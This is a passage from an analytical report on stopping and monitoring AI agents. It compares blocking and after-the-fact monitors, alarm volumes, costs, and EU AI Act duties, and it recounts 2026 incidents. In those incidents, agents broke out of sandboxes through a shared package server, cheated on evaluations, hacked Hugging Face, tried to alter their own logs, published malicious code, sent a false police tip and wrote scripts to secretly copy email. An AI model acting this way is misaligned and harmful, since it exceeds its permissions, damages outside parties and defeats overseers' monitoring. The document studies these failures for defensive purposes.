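Suppose the complaints agent takes three seconds per action, so a task lasts 50 minutes and the email with 4,000 records is ready at minute 30. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a safety analysis of coding agents inside AI laboratories, note that Anthropic and OpenAI both described monitoring that reviews a session after it ends. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* puts OpenAI's delay at about 30 minutes. If a reviewer then needs 15 minutes to confirm the alarm and an administrator needs five to cancel the token (both figures are invented), the two kinds of monitor compare as follows:

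| Minute | After-the-fact monitor | Blocking monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | The email leaves | The checkpoint holds the email, and the monitor refuses it within seconds |
| 50 | The task ends | The task ends |
| 80 | The monitor raises an alarm | |
| 95 | A reviewer confirms the alarm | |
| 100 | An administrator cancels the token | |

The after-the-fact alarm leads to a stop 70 minutes after the leak and 50 minutes after the task has ended, so it can protect only the customers whose complaints come next. To prevent the harm itself, the company needs

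d + v + s < h

where d is the time from the action to the alarm, v the time for review, s the time to carry out the stop, and h the time until the harm is irreversible. Here d is 50 minutes, v is 15, s is 5, and h is about a second. Carlucci and colleagues identify slow decision procedures and delayed signals as two reasons why a correct command to stop an agent may come too late. A faster monitor reduces only d. Even with instant detection, this company would be 20 minutes late.

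A blocking monitor works because the checkpoint delays any harm until the monitor has reached a verdict. The company could get part of this benefit by holding every outgoing attachment for two hours. The after-the-fact monitor would then have 50 minutes to spare, and few customers with a late parcel would mind the wait. But the hold is itself an architectural control, and the margin would disappear if an alarm came in after the reviewer had gone home.

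Even without such a hold, some harms can be reversed after a delay. If the agent wrongly closes a complaint or alters a record, the company can reopen the complaint or restore the record from a backup. Faulty code is easy to discard before it is merged into the main codebase, but harder to remove once other work depends on it. Carlucci and colleagues warn that a monitor's risk score may arrive after that point.

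Other harms grow until somebody intervenes. An agent that wrongly pays twenty $30 refunds an hour would cost the company $700 in 70 minutes, so halving the delay would halve the loss. Data exposure can also continue for hours, as when an internal Meta agent exposed data for two hours, but ending the exposure doesn't retrieve what somebody has already copied.

There is almost no time to stop an AI agent from sending records to a stranger, deleting the only copy of a file or paying a fraudster who empties the account at once. These actions need a check beforehand or a fixed limit. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind proposal for networks of trading agents, recommends that people verify payments, code execution and outside messages before they affect real systems. This gives a person time to stop the harm, but at high volume it would bring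 back the approval prompts that people accept almost automatically. Human verification is more practical for the few actions that are both harmful and hard to undo.

### Who reviews the alarm, and who may act

Human review often takes the most time, and the delay grows when alarms arrive faster than people can clear them. Suppose the company runs 20,000 tasks a year, which involve about 385,000 actions a week. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor has the error rates Anthropic reported, the monitor will raise about 32 correct alarms and 1,540 false ones a week. Two full-time reviewers who spend five minutes on each alarm can clear 960 a week, so after four weeks a new alarm would wait about two and a half weeks for review.

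Developers therefore filter alarms before people see them. Help Net Security reports that people at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries a week. That is enough only if the filters keep the right cases, and outsiders can't check whether they do.

Reviewers may also rely too much on the agent's own account. Carlucci and colleagues argue that people who read an agent's explanation alongside its code tend to confirm the stated intention instead of judging the code independently, even without time pressure. They infer this from how the review process works and do not measure it, but the experiments on human judges described earlier are consistent with it. The complaints company could reduce this tendency by showing reviewers the email and the customer record before the agent's explanation.

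Once a reviewer confirms an alarm, somebody must have the authority to act. Carlucci and colleagues combined leading developers' safety frameworks, laws and other public documents into a model of a generic laboratory. They found no named person or team with the authority to pause, restrict or reroute a model used internally. One named role could temporarily expand a model's use before an audit was complete, but no named role could reduce it. The laboratories may have assigned these powers privately, but outsiders have no evidence that an alarm at night would reach somebody who could withdraw the model.

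They also found no named owner for the policies that the safeguards enforce. Over several months, staff might add exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the workload grows. Each decision could be reasonable by itself, but together they would weaken several safeguards. Replacing the model could also cause a sudden gap, because staff would have tuned the monitor to the old model. These are predictions from public descriptions, and confirming them would require the laboratories' operating data.

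Perez examined a wider set of failures by having two language models code reports of AI harm. The models found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis. Where a stop had been possible, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while cases of informational, economic and societal harm mostly lacked the legal or institutional authority. Stops probably succeed more often than the 80% figure suggests, because prevented harms are less likely to be reported. The two models may also share errors, even though they come from different laboratories.

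Perez's results are compatible with the gap in the laboratories' public frameworks, because a company can fail to act whether it lacks a working stop and a person with clear authority to use it or has both. Perez describes how an escalator trapped a man at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone may use, and he died ten days later.

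A company may hesitate for a more calculated reason. If p is the probability that an alarm is correct, L the loss that a stop would prevent and C the cost of the interruption, stopping is worthwhile when

p × L > C

About 2% of the alarms in the complaints example are correct. If halting all the agents for a morning costs $5,000, a single alarm justifies it only when a leak would cost more than $250,000. If refusing one email costs $5 in staff time, the threshold is $250. The same alarm may therefore justify refusing an email but not halting all the agents.

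Using an AI monitor does not settle who should have the authority to act on its warnings. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) argues that people who delegate supervision must also decide what conclusions the supervisor's output supports and what actions it authorizes. The study covered one operator and one platform, where extra monitors and reviewers were useful but sometimes wrong. The complaints company might allow its monitor to refuse an email or pause a task, but let only a person shut down the whole service.

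### Automatic stops

The company doesn't need to wait for a person if it has decided in advance what will trigger a stop. A circuit breaker halts an activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a limit. Stock exchanges use them to pause trading when prices fall too far. The complaints company could suspend the agent's access to refunds after five in an hour, which would limit the loss in the earlier example to $150 before review. The breaker works without any check on whether the refunds are justified, so it would also trip on a day when a storm had delayed hundreds of parcels.

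An AI monitor's alarms could trip the breaker instead, but the company would have to choose how many to require. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate, requiring three alarms within a block of 50 actions would reduce unnecessary halts from about four per task to about one in every 46 tasks, if false alarms occur at random. But that breaker would not trip on a single alarm about the email with 4,000 records, so it is better suited to repeated misbehaviour than to one irreversible act.

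*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader argument for setting limits in advance. Intervening in each action defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, but people who review only patterns of behaviour may recognise a harm too late. The paper therefore proposes that the agent's owner specify its rules and values before it starts, along with the conditions that require a pause or a person's decision. Afterwards, the owner reviews what happened and revises the rules.

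An AI monitor weakens the first part of this argument, because it can check individual actions without a person having to approve them all. The second part still applies. An agent might offer each unhappy customer a slightly excessive refund, and no single offer would look serious enough to block. By the time a pattern is clear, hundreds of customers may have accepted. A spending limit set in advance would cap the loss while the monitor looked for the pattern.

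Organisations can also agree in advance how to respond to wider warning signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale with five warning levels above level 0, which is normal operation. Evidence from research alone is level 1, repeated incidents across deployments are level 3, and level 5 means that corrective measures no longer work. A response plan has to take effect well before level 5. The scale could help a laboratory decide when to withdraw a model, but it is too slow to stop a particular email.

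### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes the ability to stop a system part of human oversight. *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Developers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out, or do both.

The people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor its operation and interpret its output. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Because the article requires people to be able to both monitor and intervene, an AI monitor could help them meet the requirement but could not replace them.

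The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that answers complaints about parcels would probably not count as high-risk, and neither would most internal coding agents.

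The article also requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds this duty hard to enforce and argues that the law's focus on developers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. For example, an on-screen warning would do little to help the complaints reviewer with a queue of 1,500 alarms.

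Perez's main criticism is that a legal requirement for a stop button leaves open who may press it, on what evidence, and who is responsible if nobody does. He found binding requirements for stopping in only seven of 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. None fully explained how several organisations should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve or when the system may resume. He proposes two measures that would require operators to build the ability to stop a system before they need it. One is a duty to maintain a working stop at every point where somebody could halt an agentic system, and the other is emergency authority to order a halt at the infrastructure level.

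### What reliable blocking concedes

Supporters of monitoring can reply that a reliable blocking monitor meets all five conditions. It decides before the agent acts, the company has already authorised it to refuse, and each refusal interrupts very little. If the agent has no other route and can't alter the checkpoint, the refusal also works whether or not the agent cooperates. This reply is correct for the email in the example.

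Even on this view, the company must keep the checkpoint and the limits that stop the agent from bypassing it. An accurate enough monitor could replace only the fixed rule about recipients.

The company also has to decide what the checkpoint does when the monitor is offline, which would be almost nine hours a year at 0.1% downtime. Letting emails through leaves the agent unmonitored for those hours, while blocking them stops the company's replies to customers. The monitor can't make this choice while it is offline, so the company has to build the default into the checkpoint.

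## What monitoring and architectural limits cost

The last of the five conditions for replacing a limit is that the monitor costs less than the limit, and monitoring looks strongest on this condition. A company can put a monitor in front of agents it already runs, without redesigning them or waiting for new chips. The agents keep all their tools, so the company loses only the work that the monitor wrongly refuses. One monitor can look for leaks, false promises and deleted files at the same time, while a fixed rule usually covers a single class of action. When a better model comes out, the company can install it behind the same checkpoint without changing anything else.

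Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in the monitored mode than under the previous default. Anthropic also says that team and enterprise customers who adopted the mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The company has stopped charging most subscribers for the monitor's extra computing.

These comparisons are decent evidence that an AI monitor slows work less than having people approve actions one at a time, but they didn't test monitoring against architectural limits such as a sandbox or a cap on email recipients. The customers who switched may also have been busier to begin with, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their quality.

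Better models also make the agents more capable, so a company may have to keep buying more capable monitors just to keep up. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that prices differ by roughly a factor of ten between tiers of models.

### Computing, delay and logs

The best-documented drawbacks are those of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. These blocking monitors read conversations with Claude and stop it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points.

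A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, sharply reduced the computing required. They first replaced the separate checks on questions and answers with one classifier that reads both together, which was harder to fool but used 50% more computing. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, so the larger one had to read only the roughly 10% of traffic that the smaller one flagged. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, which reuses numbers that Claude has already computed. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the whole system used 3.5% as much computing as the older design. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the new computing overhead at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

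The complaints company can't assume that its own monitor would add an overhead of 1%. The classifiers look for one narrow kind of content, and Anthropic can read the internal activity of its own model, which a company that rents a model usually can't. Monitors that read an agent's reasoning have a higher overhead. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) cites an overhead of 20% in some cases and argues that laboratories are more likely to keep a monitor running all the time if its overhead is low.

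The overhead can be far higher than that. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) compared chain-of-thought monitors with a simple readout of an agent's internal activity. The readout used about a hundred-millionth as much computing as the agent and a billionth as much as a chain-of-thought monitor, so the monitor must have used about ten times as much as the agent. The agents were fairly small models, and the ratio would probably be lower for a large one.

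The readout was slightly less accurate than the chain-of-thought monitor at predicting an unauthorised action just before it happened, but it was still useful. When Fayyazi and colleagues restarted Gemma-4, an open-weight Google model, from moments just before it had broken a rule, it broke the rule again 70% of the time without intervention. That fell to 9% when software steered the model after the first warning and sought approval for any action that triggered a later warning, and the model still completed its authorised work. The tasks were simulated, and the method needs access to the model's internals.

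Much of the difference between a cheap monitor and an expensive one comes from how much text it reads. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* gives a formula for the cost of monitoring one task, which in simplified form is

cost = κ_in × R + κ_out × N × W

Here R is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the monitor reads, W is the number it writes to explain and score the actions once, and N is how many times it repeats the scoring to get a stable average. The two κ terms are the prices per token for reading and writing.

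Suppose each of the complaints agent's 1,000 actions adds 500 tokens to the log. A monitor that reads each action once reads 500,000 tokens per task, which costs 50 cents at a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens. If it instead rereads the whole log before every verdict, it reads about 250 million tokens, at a cost of $250. Reusing earlier computation can reduce the larger bill a good deal, but context remains expensive, and a monitor may need the earlier log entries to understand action 600.

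The company could save money by checking fewer actions. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a set of rules selected which actions a language model would examine. This cut token use by 69% and lowered the share of safe runs wrongly flagged from 11.8% to 5.9%, but it also lowered the share of unsafe runs detected from 81.5% to 72.8%. Full checking caught ten unsafe runs that the cheaper method missed, and in five of them the rules had skipped the action that revealed the unsafe behavior.

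A blocking monitor also slows the agent. If each verdict took one second, checking all 1,000 actions would add almost 17 minutes to a 50-minute complaints task. Anthropic reduces this delay in Claude Code by letting the agent read files and edit project files without a check. The monitor gives other actions a quick yes-or-no verdict unless the user has already allowed them, and it reasons at length only about those the quick verdict would block.

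Storing the logs probably costs less than it sounds, at least for this company. At about four bytes per token, 20,000 tasks a year would produce 40 gigabytes of text, which fits on a memory card. Saving the agent's full context with every action would bring the total to about 20 terabytes, which is still manageable. The bigger worry is that the log contains customers' records, so the company has to protect it and decide who may read it and for how long. For a bank with many more agents, Srikumar and Nguyen suggest recording less detail and focusing on high-risk work. They point out that network security teams often log only one data packet in 1,000. That is enough to spot traffic patterns, but not to catch a single bad email.

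### A thousand false alarms a day

Human review can cost more than the computing. Suppose a large company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If h is the share of actions that are harmful, r the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

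(r × h) / (r × h + f × (1 − h))

which is about 0.9% in this case. Catching every harmful action would raise it only to 1%, because nearly all the alarms come from the 999,990 harmless actions. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more, as these figures show for reviewers who work eight hours a day and spend five minutes on each alarm:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real | Reviewers needed |
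|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% | 104 |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 0.2% | 42 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 11 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 47% | Less than one |

Computer security researchers identified this problem decades ago. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produced 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even if a detector caught all 20, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the person in charge to stop paying attention to the alarms. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, and that few reached 1 in 1,000.

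At $40 an hour, reviewing the example's roughly 1,000 alarms a day would cost around $3,400, or less than $400 for each harmful action caught. That is cheap if a leak costs tens of thousands of dollars. Keeping reviewers attentive is the harder problem, because they would see about 110 false alarms for every real one.

A blocking monitor can avoid much of this review. When Claude Code's monitor refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. A person gets involved only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore usually leads to only one retry, so a false alarm rate of 0.4% is tolerable. However, a refused attack may also look like a false alarm, so staff at the complaints company still have to read some of the refusals if they want to find out that somebody has hijacked its agent.

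Lowering a monitor's false-alarm rate also tends to make it miss more of the actions it should stop. The quick first check in Anthropic's monitor wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding the slower second check cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. On 1,000,000 actions a day, the second check would prevent about 81,000 wrong refusals but let through roughly one more in ten of the overeager actions. The miss rates come from a small test, so the size of this trade-off is uncertain, but some trade-off is hard to avoid.

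The burden of monitoring also depends on what happens after an alarm. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe meant to detect when an agent gives in to pressure to leak information. When the threshold was set to flag about 5% of harmless calls, 59% of episodes had at least one flag. That threshold might be acceptable if each flag sent one call to a reviewer, but it would produce far too many flags if each one shut down the agent.

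Architectural limits can make monitoring cheaper by reducing the number of actions that need a check. If narrow permissions made 900,000 of the million daily actions incapable of harm, the monitor would have to check only the other 100,000. It would still raise 9 true alarms but only about 100 false ones, and reviewing them would take 9 hours a day instead of 84. Anthropic's monitor can already skip file reads, because they change nothing, and most edits, because the developer can undo them. A company that removed its limits to save money would have to subtract the cost of the extra monitoring from its savings.

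### What the limits cost

Running an architectural control takes very little time. In 50 runs on his own system in 2026, McCann measured a median action time of 0.23 milliseconds with the governance checks and 0.24 without them. The checks presumably don't make actions faster, and the average was higher with them, at 0.32 milliseconds compared with 0.26. Passing along the information the checks need adds 0.38 milliseconds per action. Together, the checks and this step would add less than half a second over 1,000 actions.

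A fuller set of controls takes longer but is still quick. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) measured 33.3 milliseconds for a task that included permission checks, single-task credentials and an audit record saved to disk. That is about 1.1% of a three-second call to a language model. If checking each of the complaints agent's actions took that long, its 50-minute task would run 33 seconds longer.

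McCann argues that a company with several monitoring layers pays for each one on every action, while a structural check is part of carrying out the action and needs no second system. McCann is right about the running cost, but a company also worried about false promises to customers has to pay for a monitor too.

The timings also leave out the cost of building the controls, which is usually much larger. McCann's approach usually requires a redesign, and he acknowledges that it may also slow down prototyping and be harder to learn. Suppose four engineers spend six months redesigning the complaints agent, at a cost of $400,000. Spread over 60,000 tasks in three years, that is $6.67 per task, about 13 times the 50 cents for a monitor that reads each action once. A company that only had to add a checkpoint to a simple agent would pay much less, but somebody would still have to update the permissions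 whenever the agent got a new tool.

How much usefulness the agent loses depends heavily on which limit the company chooses. Suppose the agent can message only the customer, and 2% of the company's 20,000 yearly complaints need a message to someone else, such as a lawyer. Staff would have to send those 400 messages themselves, which would cost $4,000 a year at 15 minutes each and $40 an hour. Removing the browser might leave the agent unable to finish half its complaints, which would cost $100,000 a year at the same rates. These figures are invented, but they show why a narrow limit on one dangerous action is easier to justify than a broad limit on what the agent can use.

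The main drawback for an AI laboratory may be slower research. Agents without live internet access can't look up a new paper or install a missing program until somebody copies it into their environment. Failures also slow research. Karliner notes in SC Media that OpenAI's July incident brought large engineering costs, delayed research and took staff away from other work. He adds that nobody knows what preventing it would have cost, so the incident doesn't show whether prevention would have been cheaper.

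Hardware controls are the slowest to arrive, since the stronger mechanisms in Huizenga's bill might come up to four years after it became law. If the chance of a disaster were 2% a year, the chance of one during a four-year wait would be almost 8%. A monitor available now has an advantage in those years, at least with operators willing to install it.

Hardware limits can also be extremely expensive if governments don't trust them. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers an agreement between states to restrain AI development. If neither side trusted the monitoring of the other's chips, the last resort would be for both to switch their chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it. Both would then lose all the economic value of running AI on those chips. Better verification would save money by letting harmless work continue.

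### When a limit is worth its cost

A company that already has a monitor can decide whether to add an architectural control by comparing the cost with the expected loss it prevents. If p₀ is the yearly probability of the loss with the monitor alone, p₁ the probability with both safeguards, L the size of the loss and C the yearly cost of the control, adding it pays when

C < (p₀ − p₁) × L

If the control cuts the yearly probability of a $1 billion loss from 2% to 0.5%, a reduction of 1.5 percentage points, it is worth up to $15 million a year. Its yearly cost, C, has to include a share of the engineering bill, the upkeep and the value of the work the agent can no longer do.

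The rule also gives the best economic argument for replacing some limits. If a better monitor reduced p₀ to 1% and the control still removed three-quarters of the remaining risk, the control would be worth $7.5 million a year instead of $15 million. A control that cost $10 million a year would then no longer be worth buying. Replacing a cheap limit is much harder to justify. One that cost $50,000 a year and also removed three-quarters of the risk would pay for itself until p₀ fell below about 1 in 15,000.

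The first difficulty with this rule is that some losses are irreversible. A company can plan for an average loss of $15 million, but it may not survive losing $1 billion at once. A 2% yearly risk of such a loss adds up to a 33% chance of at least one over 20 years, compared with about 10% for a yearly risk of 0.5%. When the loss would end the company, or cause harm that money can't repair, it makes sense to pay more than the rule allows rather than wait to learn from the first failure.

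Often much of the loss also falls on outsiders. If the complaints agent leaks 4,000 customers' records, the customers bear the fraud that follows, and the company may pay only a fine and lose some business. Let s be the share of the loss that the company bears. From its own point of view, the control pays only when

C < (p₀ − p₁) × s × L

If the company bears a tenth of the $1 billion loss, it will spend at most $1.5 million on a control that is worth $15 million to everyone in total. A monitor good enough for the company may therefore not be good enough for its customers. Liability rules, insurance requirements or regulation could narrow this gap by making the company pay more of the loss or requiring the control.

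The probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation, because the company can't measure the yearly chance of an event that has never happened. It can only measure more routine errors, such as how often its agent sends an email to the wrong address. If p₀ might be anywhere from 0.1% to 10% and the control removes three-quarters of the risk, the control is worth between $750,000 and $75 million a year. The engineering cost is much easier to estimate, which may lead managers to give it too much weight. Attackers make the probabilities even harder to estimate, because they choose their targets partly by looking at which safeguards are missing.

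The company can partly avoid the problem by working backwards from the cost. A control that costs $3 million a year and protects against a $1 billion loss pays for itself if it reduces the yearly probability of that loss by at least 0.3 percentage points. Engineers who can't say whether the risk is 2% or 5% may still agree that closing the agent's only route to the outside would reduce it by more than 0.3 points. If they can't agree on that, the company can't use the formula to decide and has to choose how bad a mistake it is willing to risk.

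## What the agent incidents of 2026 showed

In 2026, AI agents from several developers went beyond their assigned tasks and interfered with real computer systems. In most of these cases, a barrier failed and the developer was slow to notice, so the incidents provide evidence about both architectural controls and monitoring.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work, because they would have kept the models from showing their full ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200, each in a separate sandbox. About 700 of them cooperated in breaking into Hugging Face, according to *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (The New Indian Express).

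The agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

Each agent had its own isolated sandbox, and the network gave none of them a direct connection to the internet. These two barriers should have kept the agents in, but the agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let the sandboxes reach an internal server that supplied them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that agents found previously unknown flaws in this server and got online through it. They also used it to leave messages for one another. The sandboxes were therefore much less separate than they looked, and the shared server was a common cause of failure for all of them.

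OpenAI had already repaired this barrier once. After discovering that agents had gained administrator control of the server, it rebuilt the server on 6 July and blocked the flaws it knew about. Agents were back on the public internet within 47 hours.

OpenAI ran no AI monitor for misalignment on these evaluations, but its ordinary security tools raised alarms. On 27 June, one of them detected suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The attack on Hugging Face's systems began two weeks later.

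A second alert came on 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the server. Responders found the administrator-level break-in and took the server offline. But the incident response leaders did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although responders had seen it in June. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In June, at least, the difficulty was in stopping the activity after a warning.

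The alarm that finally led responders to stop the evaluation came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. A security tool had detected unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents took over part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool.

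Hugging Face had announced a break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect any of this with Hugging Face until 20 July, when it asked the company to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that it had already done so. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the story.

OpenAI has since changed both kinds of safeguard. High-risk agents must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. They may have no direct or indirect route to the internet, apart from a cached service for tasks that need one. OpenAI's expanded chain-of-thought monitoring should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they should pause the activity, whereas on 27 June the default was to let it continue.

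According to OpenAI, this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, leaving plenty of time for a pause. The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly in their chains of thought about deceiving the software that graded them. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for, and the June alert came much earlier and prevented nothing.

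Some agents also tried to alter the record of their own actions, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its monitors read. This supports keeping a monitor's evidence where the agent can't reach it, which requires an architectural control.

The number of agents makes a monitor's errors more serious. In preliminary tests on records of the incident, a monitor that OpenAI offers its customers flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Suppose a blocking monitor stopped 99% of attempts to leave a sandbox, and 700 agents each made one independent attempt. The chance that at least one would succeed is

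1 − 0.99^700 ≈ 99.9%

When agents share passwords on a message board, one successful attempt may be enough. But if the first alarm halted the whole evaluation, the monitor would have a 99% chance of ending it at the first attempt. A monitor of cooperating agents is therefore much more useful if it can stop all of them, and the operator has to build that ability in advance.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

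OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, announced on 30 July, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The earliest happened in April. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

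The test environments, which a partner had built for Anthropic, were meant to have no internet connection. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the two companies left the connection open. The models therefore had no barrier to break through. Their prompts also wrongly stated that they had no internet access, which gave them some reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

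Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on this single layer of defence. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The three incidents consisted of six runs among roughly 141,000 transcripts, so a sample could easily miss them.

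The search that followed also missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic had used AI agents to look for transcripts with possible internet access, and the agents overlooked the set, according to an assessment the company published that September. Staff found it in August while assembling records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million, or roughly 2%, for Claude to read, and Claude found no further cases of similar severity.

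Two of the models stopped or tried to stop by themselves. An internal research model ended its attack when it realised that the systems were real. But when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued, so the good outcome may have been luck. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but a flaw in the test setup prevented it. It then gained administrator access to somebody else's system, and the session ended only when its computing budget ran out, according to SecurityWeek. The budget was an architectural limit, though nobody had set it for that purpose.

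Anthropic paused some of its evaluations and training while it made changes. It deployed a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger sandboxes.

Partners that test the developer's unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now keep them offline by default and verify the configuration before every evaluation. They must tell the model what is out of bounds and run a monitor that can end the exercise. They must also confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when it isn't. This last check takes little effort, and neither a monitor nor a barrier would replace it.

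### Agents with permission to be online

Some agents misbehaved on the internet when their developers or testers had deliberately given them access. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* recounts tests at AISI in which agents, including Claude Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions online in 10 of 122 runs. During these tests, an agent tried to place malicious code in an open-source project, but the project's maintainer refused it. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Because the agents had internet access, the tests depended on the models' own restraint and on someone noticing when it failed.

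Anthropic published more cases on 9 October, which were much less harmful than the earlier ones but came from ordinary work with websites rather than staged attacks. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes models that submitted real forms without permission, exploited a flaw in a university's server and obtained public data without paying the required fee. One case arose while an Anthropic researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 for internal work.

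In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample text for a form. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no investigator received it. A browser that could not submit forms would have stopped the tip without a monitor or a more careful prompt, but it would also have prevented the agent from doing any task that requires submitting a form.

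Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restriction will remain until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic is thus treating the restriction as something that good monitoring might eventually let it relax, which is the most modest version of the claim that monitoring can replace architectural controls.

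In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and a new system for reporting them, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. OpenAI reported another case on 18 November. After its context was reset, an OpenAI agent wrote, but never ran, scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist planted instructions.

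The complaints company could plausibly face the same problem. A monitor that read the agent's code could have raised an alert before the script ran, whereas one that examined only outgoing messages would have had nothing to examine until then. The company's recipient check would have blocked the copies either way, as long as the script had to send them through the checkpoint.

### How the developers found out

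The time to detection varied from minutes to months:

| Incident | Began | Discovered | Delay | How the developer found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | An alert about OpenAI's own systems, then contact with Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April (the earliest) | July | About 3 months | A search after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months | Work on records for METR |
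| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | Anthropic's wider review |
| OpenAI model in training reaches the internet | September | September | 15 minutes | Automated monitoring |

The nine-day figure for Hugging Face understates the wait, because agents first gained unauthorised internet access through the server on 26 May and an internal team noticed some of this at about that time. Philadelphia's police department called its own wait for a report "unacceptable".

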